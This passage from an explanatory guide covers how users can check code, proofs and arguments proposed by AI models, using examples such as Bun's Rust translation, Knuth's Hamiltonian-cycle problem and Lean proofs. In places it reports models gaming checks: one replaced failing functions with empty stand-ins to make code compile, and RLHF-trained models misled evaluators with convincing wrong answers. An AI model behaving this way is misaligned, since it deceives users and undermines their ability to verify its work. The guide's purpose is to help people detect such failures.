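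METR also looked for good fixes that the tests had rejected, and found them for only 1 of 27 problems. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but OpenAI examined the problems most likely to have faulty tests. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected the particular solutions its models wrote. With so few problems, METR's result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

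### What Bun's tests showed

The developers of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, used an existing test suite for a much more demanding task. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

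Sumner wanted to prevent crashes and memory leaks that kept recurring in the Zig version. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. But successful compilation was a weak check. When Sumner asked the model to make everything compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

The test suite was much harder to satisfy. It was written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux alone, it had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version once it passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests, and he confirmed himself that they were actually running, which is where Sakana's evaluation had failed.

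The tests were good evidence that the new version behaved as expected in the situations they covered. But by July, the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced. The formula for random tests can't predict that number, because people choose the cases in a test suite and leave gaps.

One bug came from a line that added a file to a list and checked the result. The model wrote this line in Rust as a kind of check that the compiler removes from the released version, so that version never added the file. Development versions worked correctly, so anyone testing a proposed method should test the version they will use.

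Another bug came from a temporary value that the model had left in the code. The bug cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Short lists are best for catching the pair-finding bug, but no small test would have caught this one, so a user also needs to test a few inputs as large as the largest they expect.

The same part of the code shows why an old program can be a flawed standard for checking a new one. The Zig version had a bug that could make it write beyond the end of a list, and the model translated the bug faithfully. On Mac and Linux, the old version didn't check for this, while the new one stopped with an error. The two versions behaved differently because the new one exposed a bug that was already in the old one.

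After the merge, the team began running Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on automatically generated inputs around the clock. By July, 100 billion of these runs had led to about 15 fixes. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) described a report that one function could leave the program pointing at memory that was no longer valid, but only under specific patterns of use.

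The release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) list at least nine more bugs introduced in version 1.4.0, the first full release in Rust. One caused web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less to time out too early. The translation may not have caused all of them, since the 1.4 release also included many new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues, according to Bun.

Sumner measured separately whether the new version was better, because passing the old tests couldn't show that. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Most speed tests showed gains of 2% to 5%. Some of the improvements, including part of the memory reduction, came from work done after the translation.

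Prisma, which runs customers' software on Bun, tested the new version on failures it had seen itself, such as connections that didn't recover after a pause. It found that the new version behaved better than the stable release under its own conditions, but thought the translated code still needed review. This is probably the most useful evidence for other companies with the same problems, because Prisma knew which failures mattered and could check whether they were fixed.

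### Correct code that is not secure

A program can pass tests of ordinary behaviour and still be open to attack, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users would never send. A hash set, for example, is fast because it spreads its numbers over many slots and searches only one of them. In some programming languages, someone who knows the rule for choosing slots can supply 10,000 numbers that all land in the same slot. Each search then checks the earlier entries one by one, which can bring back the tens of millions of comparisons that the new method was supposed to avoid.

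Every answer would still be correct, so differential testing on random lists would find nothing. The risk is small if the company's own staff enter the invoices, but it matters if strangers can upload lists to a public website. To check for it, the user has to time the program on lists designed to slow it down.

An oracle can also share a security flaw with the program under test. When Bun opens a secure connection, it checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. According to Sumner's notes for version 1.4.1, Bun could check the certificate against a name supplied with the request instead of the name in the web address. In some programs, the supplied name comes from an outside user. Sumner calls the old behaviour an insecure default, but it matched a standard module of Node.js, the older system that Bun imitates, so a test that compared Bun with that module would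 have passed.

### Whether the requirement was right

All of these checks compare a program with a description of what it should do, and the description may be wrong. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) distinguishes what people need from the written requirement, and the requirement from the technical specification that programmers work from.

Shaw retells a forty-year-old example about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor. The programmers thought they meant the settings the computer controlled, such as valve positions. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that let in a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. The computer left the valve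 open, and the reactor overheated. Tests written by the same programmers would have confirmed that the valve stayed where it was.

The pair-finding program depends on a similar choice of words. For the list [4, 4] and a target of 8, the double loop and the correct hash set both return yes, because the two 4s are different entries. That is right if the customer has two invoices for £4. If someone entered the same invoice twice, the right answer is no, and both programs give the same wrong answer every time. The user has to look at the invoices or ask whoever enters them to find out which case applies.

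Other people may also depend on behaviour that no requirement mentions. Shaw describes how a team at a semiconductor plant changed data it collected for its own use, then received complaints from other teams that had come to rely on it. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble, because other programs had already corrected for it. Similarly, a program that expects the pair 1 and 7 could fail when the new method returns 2 and 6.

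Tests of the code's current behaviour also can't show how easy it will be to change. Suppose the company later decides to accept payments that are up to 5p too high or too low. In the double loop, the user changes one comparison. The hash set can find only exact matches, so the program has to look for 11 amounts for each invoice. It will still be fast, but a user who doesn't understand hash sets may not know how to make the change. The user can try a few changes on both versions, but can't foresee every change the code will need over the next few years.

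Sumner tried to limit this problem by keeping the Rust code as close as possible to the Zig code, so that people who understood the old version would understand the new one. He says the two feel very similar to work with, and Prisma found the new code easier to contribute to. These are early impressions from people who wanted the translation to succeed or had already benefited from it. Even experienced maintainers don't fully agree on what counts as acceptable code. The four who reviewed code for METR rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had already accepted.

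## Checking a proposed argument or proof

A user can compare a proposed program with an old one by running both, but can't run an argument and often has no older version to compare it with. Some answers, though, are much easier to check than to find, and a user can safely accept one that passes the check even if its source is often wrong.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose a user needs two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Dividing by each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, because the smaller factor, 89, is the 24th prime. If a model proposes 89 and 97, the user can check the answer with one multiplication, 89 × 97 = 8,633. For well-chosen numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply the factors almost instantly, but no published method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

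The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check, even if the answer was hard to find. A good certificate is short, and a person or computer can check it by following fixed steps. The checker doesn't need to know how the model found it, so it wouldn't matter if the model had guessed 89.

A certificate supports only the claim that the check covers. Multiplying 89 by 97 shows that 8,633 is not prime, but it doesn't show that 89 and 97 are prime. Often only one of two possible answers has a short certificate. If a program reports that two invoices add up to a payment, it can list them and the user can add them. If it reports that no two invoices do, there is no pair to add, so the user has to check the search itself.

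*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check. Some require an object with certain properties, and a program tests each property. Others require a construction that beats the best published one. A third kind requires an exact formula for a number that mathematicians have only calculated as a decimal, and a program compares the formula's value with that decimal to up to 20 digits.

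Wang and colleagues acknowledge that matching digits do not prove a formula. For example, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744, so the two agree to more than 20 digits, but they are not equal.

### Freivalds' test

Sometimes the answer alone is enough for a quick check. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a model proposes a faster method and uses it to produce a matrix C, which it says is the product of A and B. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test that doesn't repeat the whole calculation:

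1. Toss a coin for each column of B, and write the results as a list r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two answers.

If C is correct, the answers always agree. Each round takes at most about 3 million multiplications.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A and B give (22, 50) but C gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. Two of the four possible lists expose it.

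If C is wrong, at least half of the lists reveal the error. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. Some row of D then has a non-zero entry d. Multiplying that row by r gives d times the coin toss for that entry's column, plus an amount that depends only on the other tosses. Changing that one toss from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can't be zero both times. The lists split into pairs that differ only in that toss, so at least one list in each pair reveals the error.

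After k independent rounds, a wrong answer passes every time with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. This bound is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than 1 in a million after 20. Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, far fewer than a billion.

Each round of Freivalds' test has at least a one-half chance of catching an error, even if only one of the million entries in C is wrong. Random tests of a program are weaker because a bug may affect only a tiny share of inputs. The guarantee for Freivalds' test depends on the model not having access to the coin tosses when it produces C. It also assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when C is correct.

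### Claude's Cycles

Certificates are less useful for a claim about infinitely many cases. In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) recounts running into this difficulty while writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

His problem concerns a cube of m × m × m rooms. Each room has coordinates i, j and k, which run from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way corridors leave each room, one for each coordinate. A corridor raises its coordinate by 1, or takes it from m − 1 back to 0. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every room exactly once and returns to the start. The task is to divide all the corridors among three such routes, for every m greater than 2. For m = 3, there are 27 rooms and 81 corridors, so each route uses 27 corridors.

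Knuth had solved the problem for m = 3 and had been working on the general case for several weeks. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Each solution was a certificate for one size, because anyone could check it by following the three routes and ticking off the rooms. Together they made it likely that solutions always existed, but they didn't give a rule for finding them.

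Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the problem in Knuth's wording and told it to record its progress after every program it ran. Claude's simple formulas failed, and its searches solved small cases without revealing a pattern. Sorting the rooms by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, was more useful. Every corridor raises s by 1, or takes it from m − 1 back to 0. In its thirtieth exploration, Claude returned to an earlier solution and noticed that, for each value of s, the choice of corridor depended on only one coordinate. About an hour into the session, this led to a general rule.

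The table shows which coordinate each route raises, in Knuth's simplified version of the rule.

| Value of s | Condition | First route | Second route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| 1 to m − 2 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 1 to m − 2 | any other i | j | i | k |
| m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |

Every row contains i, j and k once each, so no two routes use the same corridor. It is harder to see that each route visits every room before returning to the start.

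Claude's program produced valid routes for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then tested every odd m up to 101, where the cube has more than a million rooms, and found no failures. Knuth thought it quite reasonable for Stappers to conclude that the odd case was solved, but still wanted a rigorous proof.

Knuth's calculations show how a few successful tests can mislead. He extended each of the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 to larger cubes by a fixed rule. Only 1,012 still worked for m = 5, and 16 of those failed for m = 7. Someone who had tested one of those 16 only for m = 3 and m = 5 would have wrongly accepted it. The other 996 work for every odd m greater than 1, but establishing that took an argument.

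Knuth's proof starts from the fact that the first route raises i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. The route therefore stays among the rooms with i = 0 until it meets that condition, and the proof has to show that it has visited all of them by then. Each time the route returns to s = 0, k has gone up by 2, wrapping from m − 1 to 0. When m is odd, repeatedly adding 2 in this way reaches every value of k. For m = 5, the successive values are 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, which covers all five. For m = 6, they would be 3, 5 and 1, and the route would move on with half the values missing. Knuth gives similar arguments for the other values of i and the other two routes.

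Claude made less progress with even values of m. Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, used GPT-5.3-Codex to produce a program for even m from 8 upwards and tested it on every even m up to 200 and some larger ones. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that Knuth calls "apparently flawless". Kim Morrison had already translated Knuth's proof for odd m into the proof assistant Lean, which Knuth welcomed because he had been making more mistakes lately.

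None of this work established that Claude's rule was the best. Knuth worked out that 760 rules of the same type are valid for all odd m, and the few he examined were no nicer than Claude's. Maximilian Reitbauer then found a simpler rule, number 369 on Knuth's list, which uses only s and j.

### A counterexample a reader can compute

Knuth needed a proof because he wanted a rule for infinitely many sizes. A single counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, and a reader can check it without knowing how anyone found it.

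The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939, is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes three numbers and returns three numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the rates at which the outputs change, describes how the map stretches or squeezes space near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is never zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. No map can undo the first if it sends two different points to the same output.

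On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Pissolato (2026), in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives the formulas:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first check is that three different points give the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4), almost every term disappears and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives:

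f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), xy is again −3/2. The value of f₁ is the same, while every term in f₂ and f₃ changes sign, so both are still 0. Three different points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse.

The second check is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. This requires nine derivatives and a long expansion, which a computer algebra program can do almost at once. A user who doesn't trust the program's algebra can calculate the determinant at random points instead. If it were not always −2, its difference from −2 would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 15. If each coordinate is chosen at random from a million whole numbers, such a polynomial is zero with probability at most 15 in a million. A few exact calculations therefore leave very little doubt.

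There is also good evidence that other people have checked the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that researchers verified it within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book about the conjecture in 2000, gives a simpler way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that a geometric explanation followed four days after the announcement. Readers could therefore confirm the counterexample before anyone had publicly explained why it worked.

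The counterexample also works in higher dimensions, because any extra coordinates can stay unchanged. It doesn't settle the conjecture in two dimensions, which was still open when *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) appeared in November.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant can turn a long proof into something a computer can check. The process has three steps:

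1. A person or a model writes the definitions and the statement in a formal language.
2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language.
3. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms (the assumptions that the proof takes as given). Lean lets an author add axioms or use `sorry` to leave a step unproved. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on a `sorry`.

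Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. Suppose the user wants a proof that a billing program never charges for a cancelled invoice. The formal definition treats an invoice as cancelled if its status is "canceled", but the company's file spells the word "cancelled". No invoice in the file meets the definition, so the statement is true even of a program that bills every customer in full, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

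Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, include a human check of the formal premises and conclusion. They point out that an error there would be especially hard to notice, because people tend to trust a proof that a proof assistant has accepted. Their procedure establishes only that the formal proof is valid, not that the original proof in ordinary language is. They warn readers not to treat any of the proofs in their report as correct yet, because the human checks were unfinished.

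A formal proof can hide an error in the informal proof it was based on. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted its proof. A user who saw only that acceptance could easily think the original proof was right.

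Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma, a smaller result used in the main proof, limits how large certain derivatives can be. The written version controls derivatives up to order m using information about another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest formal version requires that information up to order m + 5, so it assumes more and doesn't establish the lemma in the paper.

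The written lemma may still be true, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the main theorem. But someone who wants to use the written lemma in other work can't rely on the Lean proof, because Lean checked a different lemma. The mismatch can also affect the main statement, as it did for some of the Erdős problems.

The user therefore has to read the formal statement, look up each definition it depends on and test it on examples. In the billing case, the user could check whether a particular cancelled invoice meets the definition. These checks are usually much less work than reading the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the length of OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof as about 230,000 lines.

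### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some results came with Lean proofs, while others had only a written argument.

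OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI revised another 14. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems and that it had published about half of the results without full verification.

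Proof assistants are good at catching sign errors, because a step with the wrong sign normally fails. People can miss these errors, particularly when they are in a different document from the one being checked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a construction used in two related manuscripts. A reader could have checked every new step in those two without finding the mistake. When Lean accepts a proof, it has also checked the earlier results that the proof uses, unless the author added them as axioms.

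Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by 29 November, according to OpenAI's repository. It describes a review that is far from finished. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

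*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a check of 11 of OpenAI's preprints with an AI tool that its author helped to develop. The tool found a significant mistake in every preprint, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. So a result can be true even if its proof contains an error. The error matters more to someone who wants to reuse the argument, because their own work may depend on the faulty step.

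If a result has a Lean proof, a reader who needs only the theorem can concentrate on the formal statement, its definitions and its axioms. Otherwise, they have to check the whole argument and everything it relies on, or wait for experts to do so, which may take a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been formally verified.

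### Checks for an argument with no certificate

Most arguments a user gets from a model come with neither a certificate nor a formal proof. Suppose a van drives to a customer at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. To find the average speed for the whole trip, the model proposes averaging the two speeds, which gives 45 km/h. The user can test this method in several ways.

The simplest check is to try a particular case. If the customer is 60 km away, the van takes two hours to get there and one hour to return. It covers 120 km in three hours, so its average speed is 40 km/h and the proposed method is wrong. The choice of case matters because the wrong method would have given the right answer if both speeds had been 30 km/h.

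A limiting case takes one quantity to an extreme. As the return speed approaches zero, the trip takes ever longer, so the average speed for the whole trip must also approach zero. The proposed method gives an average that approaches 15 km/h. The user can make this check without knowing the correct formula.

To derive the answer independently, the user starts from the definition of average speed, total distance divided by total time. If the customer is d kilometres away, the average is 2d / (d/30 + d/60), which is 40 km/h for any distance. This works best before the user has read the model's derivation closely, because the user may otherwise copy its mistake.

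These checks test the conclusion, but when a proof is too advanced for them, the user may have to look for weaknesses in the argument. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) identified four kinds of weakness from mathematicians' reports on models' answers to the first set of First Proof problems.

| Failure | What happened in First Proof | What a reader can check |
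|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A model cited lemmas that did not exist | Find the exact statement in the source |
| Smuggled premise | A model called a false claim "a fundamental result" | Look for claims with no proof or source |
| Changed problem | A model used a method that the question ruled out | Compare the solution with the question |
| Steps that may not fit together | A model solved the problem near each corner of a surface but did not show that the solutions fitted together | Look for an argument that joins the parts |

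Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three of the problems. None solved its problem. An automatic search matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers. The other six were uncertain, and the researchers did not confirm that any was fabricated. But every proof relied on at least one important claim that it did not justify.

This sample is too small to show how common either failure is. The researchers chose the three problems because the earlier reports described fabricated citations or smuggled premises in them. They also used a relatively weak model, though stronger models had fabricated citations on one of the same problems. The eight proofs still show that a proof can fail even when its citations seem sound.

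Tracing a citation means finding the result and comparing it with the claim, not just confirming that the paper exists. In a case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an AI system needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and its instructions required it to quote the theorem in full. It cited a freely available survey instead. The survey was real and covered the same subject, but its statement of the theorem left out the part that the proof needed.

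Premises assumed without proof are harder to find. One of the three problems asked whether two probability distributions agree about which events have probability zero. They don't, but Gemini said they did. In one attempt, it started from the false claim that the first distribution agrees in this way with a simpler one, then reasoned correctly from there. A reader who checked only whether each step followed from the one before would have missed the false claim.

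Phrases such as "standard argument" and "it is well known" can be a warning sign of an unjustified claim. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched for them automatically and asked a model to judge each passage. This method found an unjustified claim in only four of the eight proofs. The other four used real theorems or familiar calculations where they did not apply, without any such phrase.

To test whether an argument assumes its conclusion, the reader can list every claim it uses without proof and ask whether someone who doubted the conclusion would accept them. The reader can also find where the argument uses each condition in the problem. For example, Knuth's proof needs m to be odd when k repeatedly goes up by 2. An argument that never used this condition would have to be wrong, because it would also apply to m = 2, which has been proved to have no solution. One of Gemini's proofs never used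 the special term that made the problem difficult, and it applied a theorem that holds only without that term.

### Reasoning with no formal answer

An argument in everyday work often mixes facts, calculations, predictions and preferences, so no single check can settle it. Suppose a company sends an invoice on the day of each job, and customers pay 30 days later. A model proposes sending each customer one bill at the end of the month instead. The reason given is that fewer bills are easier to deal with, so the company will be paid sooner.

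A limiting case shows that the argument is missing something. If fewer bills always meant earlier payment, the company should send only one a year. But customers would then wait up to a year for a bill, and they would be unlikely to pay before it arrived.

The user can also estimate the effect independently. If jobs are spread evenly over the month, a monthly bill goes out about 15 days after the average job. The company will be paid sooner only if customers pay the monthly bills more than 15 days faster than they pay now. This calculation doesn't show whether they will, but it turns the model's vague prediction into one the user can test.

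The company may already send monthly bills to some customers, and its records would show how quickly they pay. But those customers may be large businesses that pay on a fixed schedule, so they may not be a good guide to the rest. It would be better to choose some ordinary customers at random, bill them monthly for a few months and compare them with the others.

Even a clear result may not show which option is better. If monthly billing saves two hours of office work but delays payment by a week, the company has to decide which matters more. The model can set out the consequences, but the company can't settle that choice by proof or experiment.

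## When a model helps with the check

A user who doubts a proposal can ask a model to help check it. Suppose the model has proposed using a hash set to match a payment to two invoices. If it writes a script that runs the old and new programs on thousands of short lists, it saves the user perhaps half an hour of typing, and the result depends on the old program's output. If it writes three paragraphs on why hash sets are fast, the user has the same work as before, and the model could have written them just as easily about the faulty version.

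The script makes an independent check easier, while the paragraphs only make the proposal more convincing. To tell which kind of help they have received, users can ask whether the help would have looked different if the proposal had been wrong.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with sources in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a prepared reply from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The reply came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

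The first two rows of the table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last row averages their accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participant's own accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

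Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Without explanations or sources, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, but only 27.6% after an answer with one. Most of Theta's explanations didn't give readers anything to test, unlike the marked paths in the maze experiments.

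Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Dividing those figures gives about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

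Sources help mainly if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links. The links were real and mostly accurate, which users can't assume in general. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so people can trust an answer more because of links they haven't opened.

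A model can make a source easier to check by quoting the sentence that supports its claim. The user then only has to find that sentence and read the text around it, instead of searching the whole page for support.

### Stated confidence

A model can also indicate how uncertain its answer is. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on models appropriately and others did not.

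A stated confidence of 95% is an estimate of p, the chance that the proposal is right. If it is accurate, the user can use it to decide how much time to spend checking, though it doesn't make any check quicker. Suppose a wrong billing method would waste five hours and a check catches 80% of errors. If the proposal has a 95% chance of being right, the check is worth up to 12 minutes. If proposals with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 70% of the time, it is worth up to 72 minutes.

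A user who keeps a record of the model's contradictions can note the stated confidence beside each one and later count how many were right. If the stated confidence is 95% for everything, including the mistakes, it doesn't help the user choose what to check.

### Training for human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This training can reward wrong answers that sound right if people sometimes approve them.

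In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models. One answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. In a pilot, the students had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

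Training barely improved the accuracy of either model, but evaluators accepted a larger share of wrong answers afterwards. For the stories, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and a second version of the training gave a similar increase. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code. The model that scored the story answers wasn't given the story, and the model that wrote them was given such a short extract that it couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Neither had much chance of learning to favour the truth over a persuasive argument. The researchers repeated only one version of the experiment,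 with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues found that the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun it or repeat the tests with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 fits that description. The reported increases are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does, but the risk is not in dispute.

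The programming experiment still illustrates that passing easy tests is weaker evidence that a program works if training rewards the model for passing them. A user who tries two easy inputs may be repeating a check the model has already learned to pass, so an awkward input is more informative.

### Tests that the model writes

A test consists of an input and an expected result, and a model can get the expected result wrong for the same reason that it got the program wrong. If it thinks that an invoice may pair with itself, it could write both the faulty hash set program and this test:

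```python
assert has_pair([4], 8) == True
```

The faulty program passes, but the user can find the mistake without reading the program, by asking whether a list with one invoice can contain two invoices that add up to £8. Checking the expected results of a few short tests takes about a minute and is much less work than writing the tests.

Nobody can check thousands of expected results by hand, so when there are many tests, the old program should supply the expected results. The model then writes only the script that generates the lists and compares the two programs' answers. That script can also be wrong. For example, it might compare the new program with itself and report perfect agreement. To check the script, the user can run it on a program with a known bug, such as the faulty hash set. If it finds no disagreement, either the script isn't working or its lists are too long to trigger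 the bug.

A test suite can also become less informative as models improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and used a larger set of tests to identify the wrong ones. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. These models are old, but the pattern held across all 17, and it confirms a result Stroebl and colleagues reported in 2024. A likely reason is that stronger models make fewer obvious errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors involve unusual inputs.

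This can outweigh the stronger model's better accuracy. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, 500 of them wrong, and 1.5% of the wrong ones, about 8, pass the tests. A stronger model writes only 100 wrong programs in 1,000, but 31% of those, or 31, pass. About 1.5% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3.3% of the stronger model's. These accuracies are invented, and the stronger model still produces far more correct programs. But a user who changes models can't assume that passing the same tests means as much as before.

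Iyengar also studied automatic graders that give each answer a score. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 graders passed more wrong mathematics answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. After he adjusted the pass mark for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. Ordinary program tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the user has to add harder tests.

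### When a second model adds evidence

Instead of writing tests, the user can ask another model to review the proposal. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors independently of the model that made them. Then 20 wrong proposals get through, or 2% of all proposals. Now suppose that the reviewer shares the first model's blind spot on half of the wrong proposals and always misses those errors. All 50 of those get through, along with 20% of the other 50, which makes 60 wrong proposals, or 6% of all proposals.

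More reviewers help much less if they all have the same blind spot:

| Reviewers | Wrong proposals left, independent errors | Wrong proposals left, blind spot in half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 20 | 60 |
| Two | 4 | 52 |
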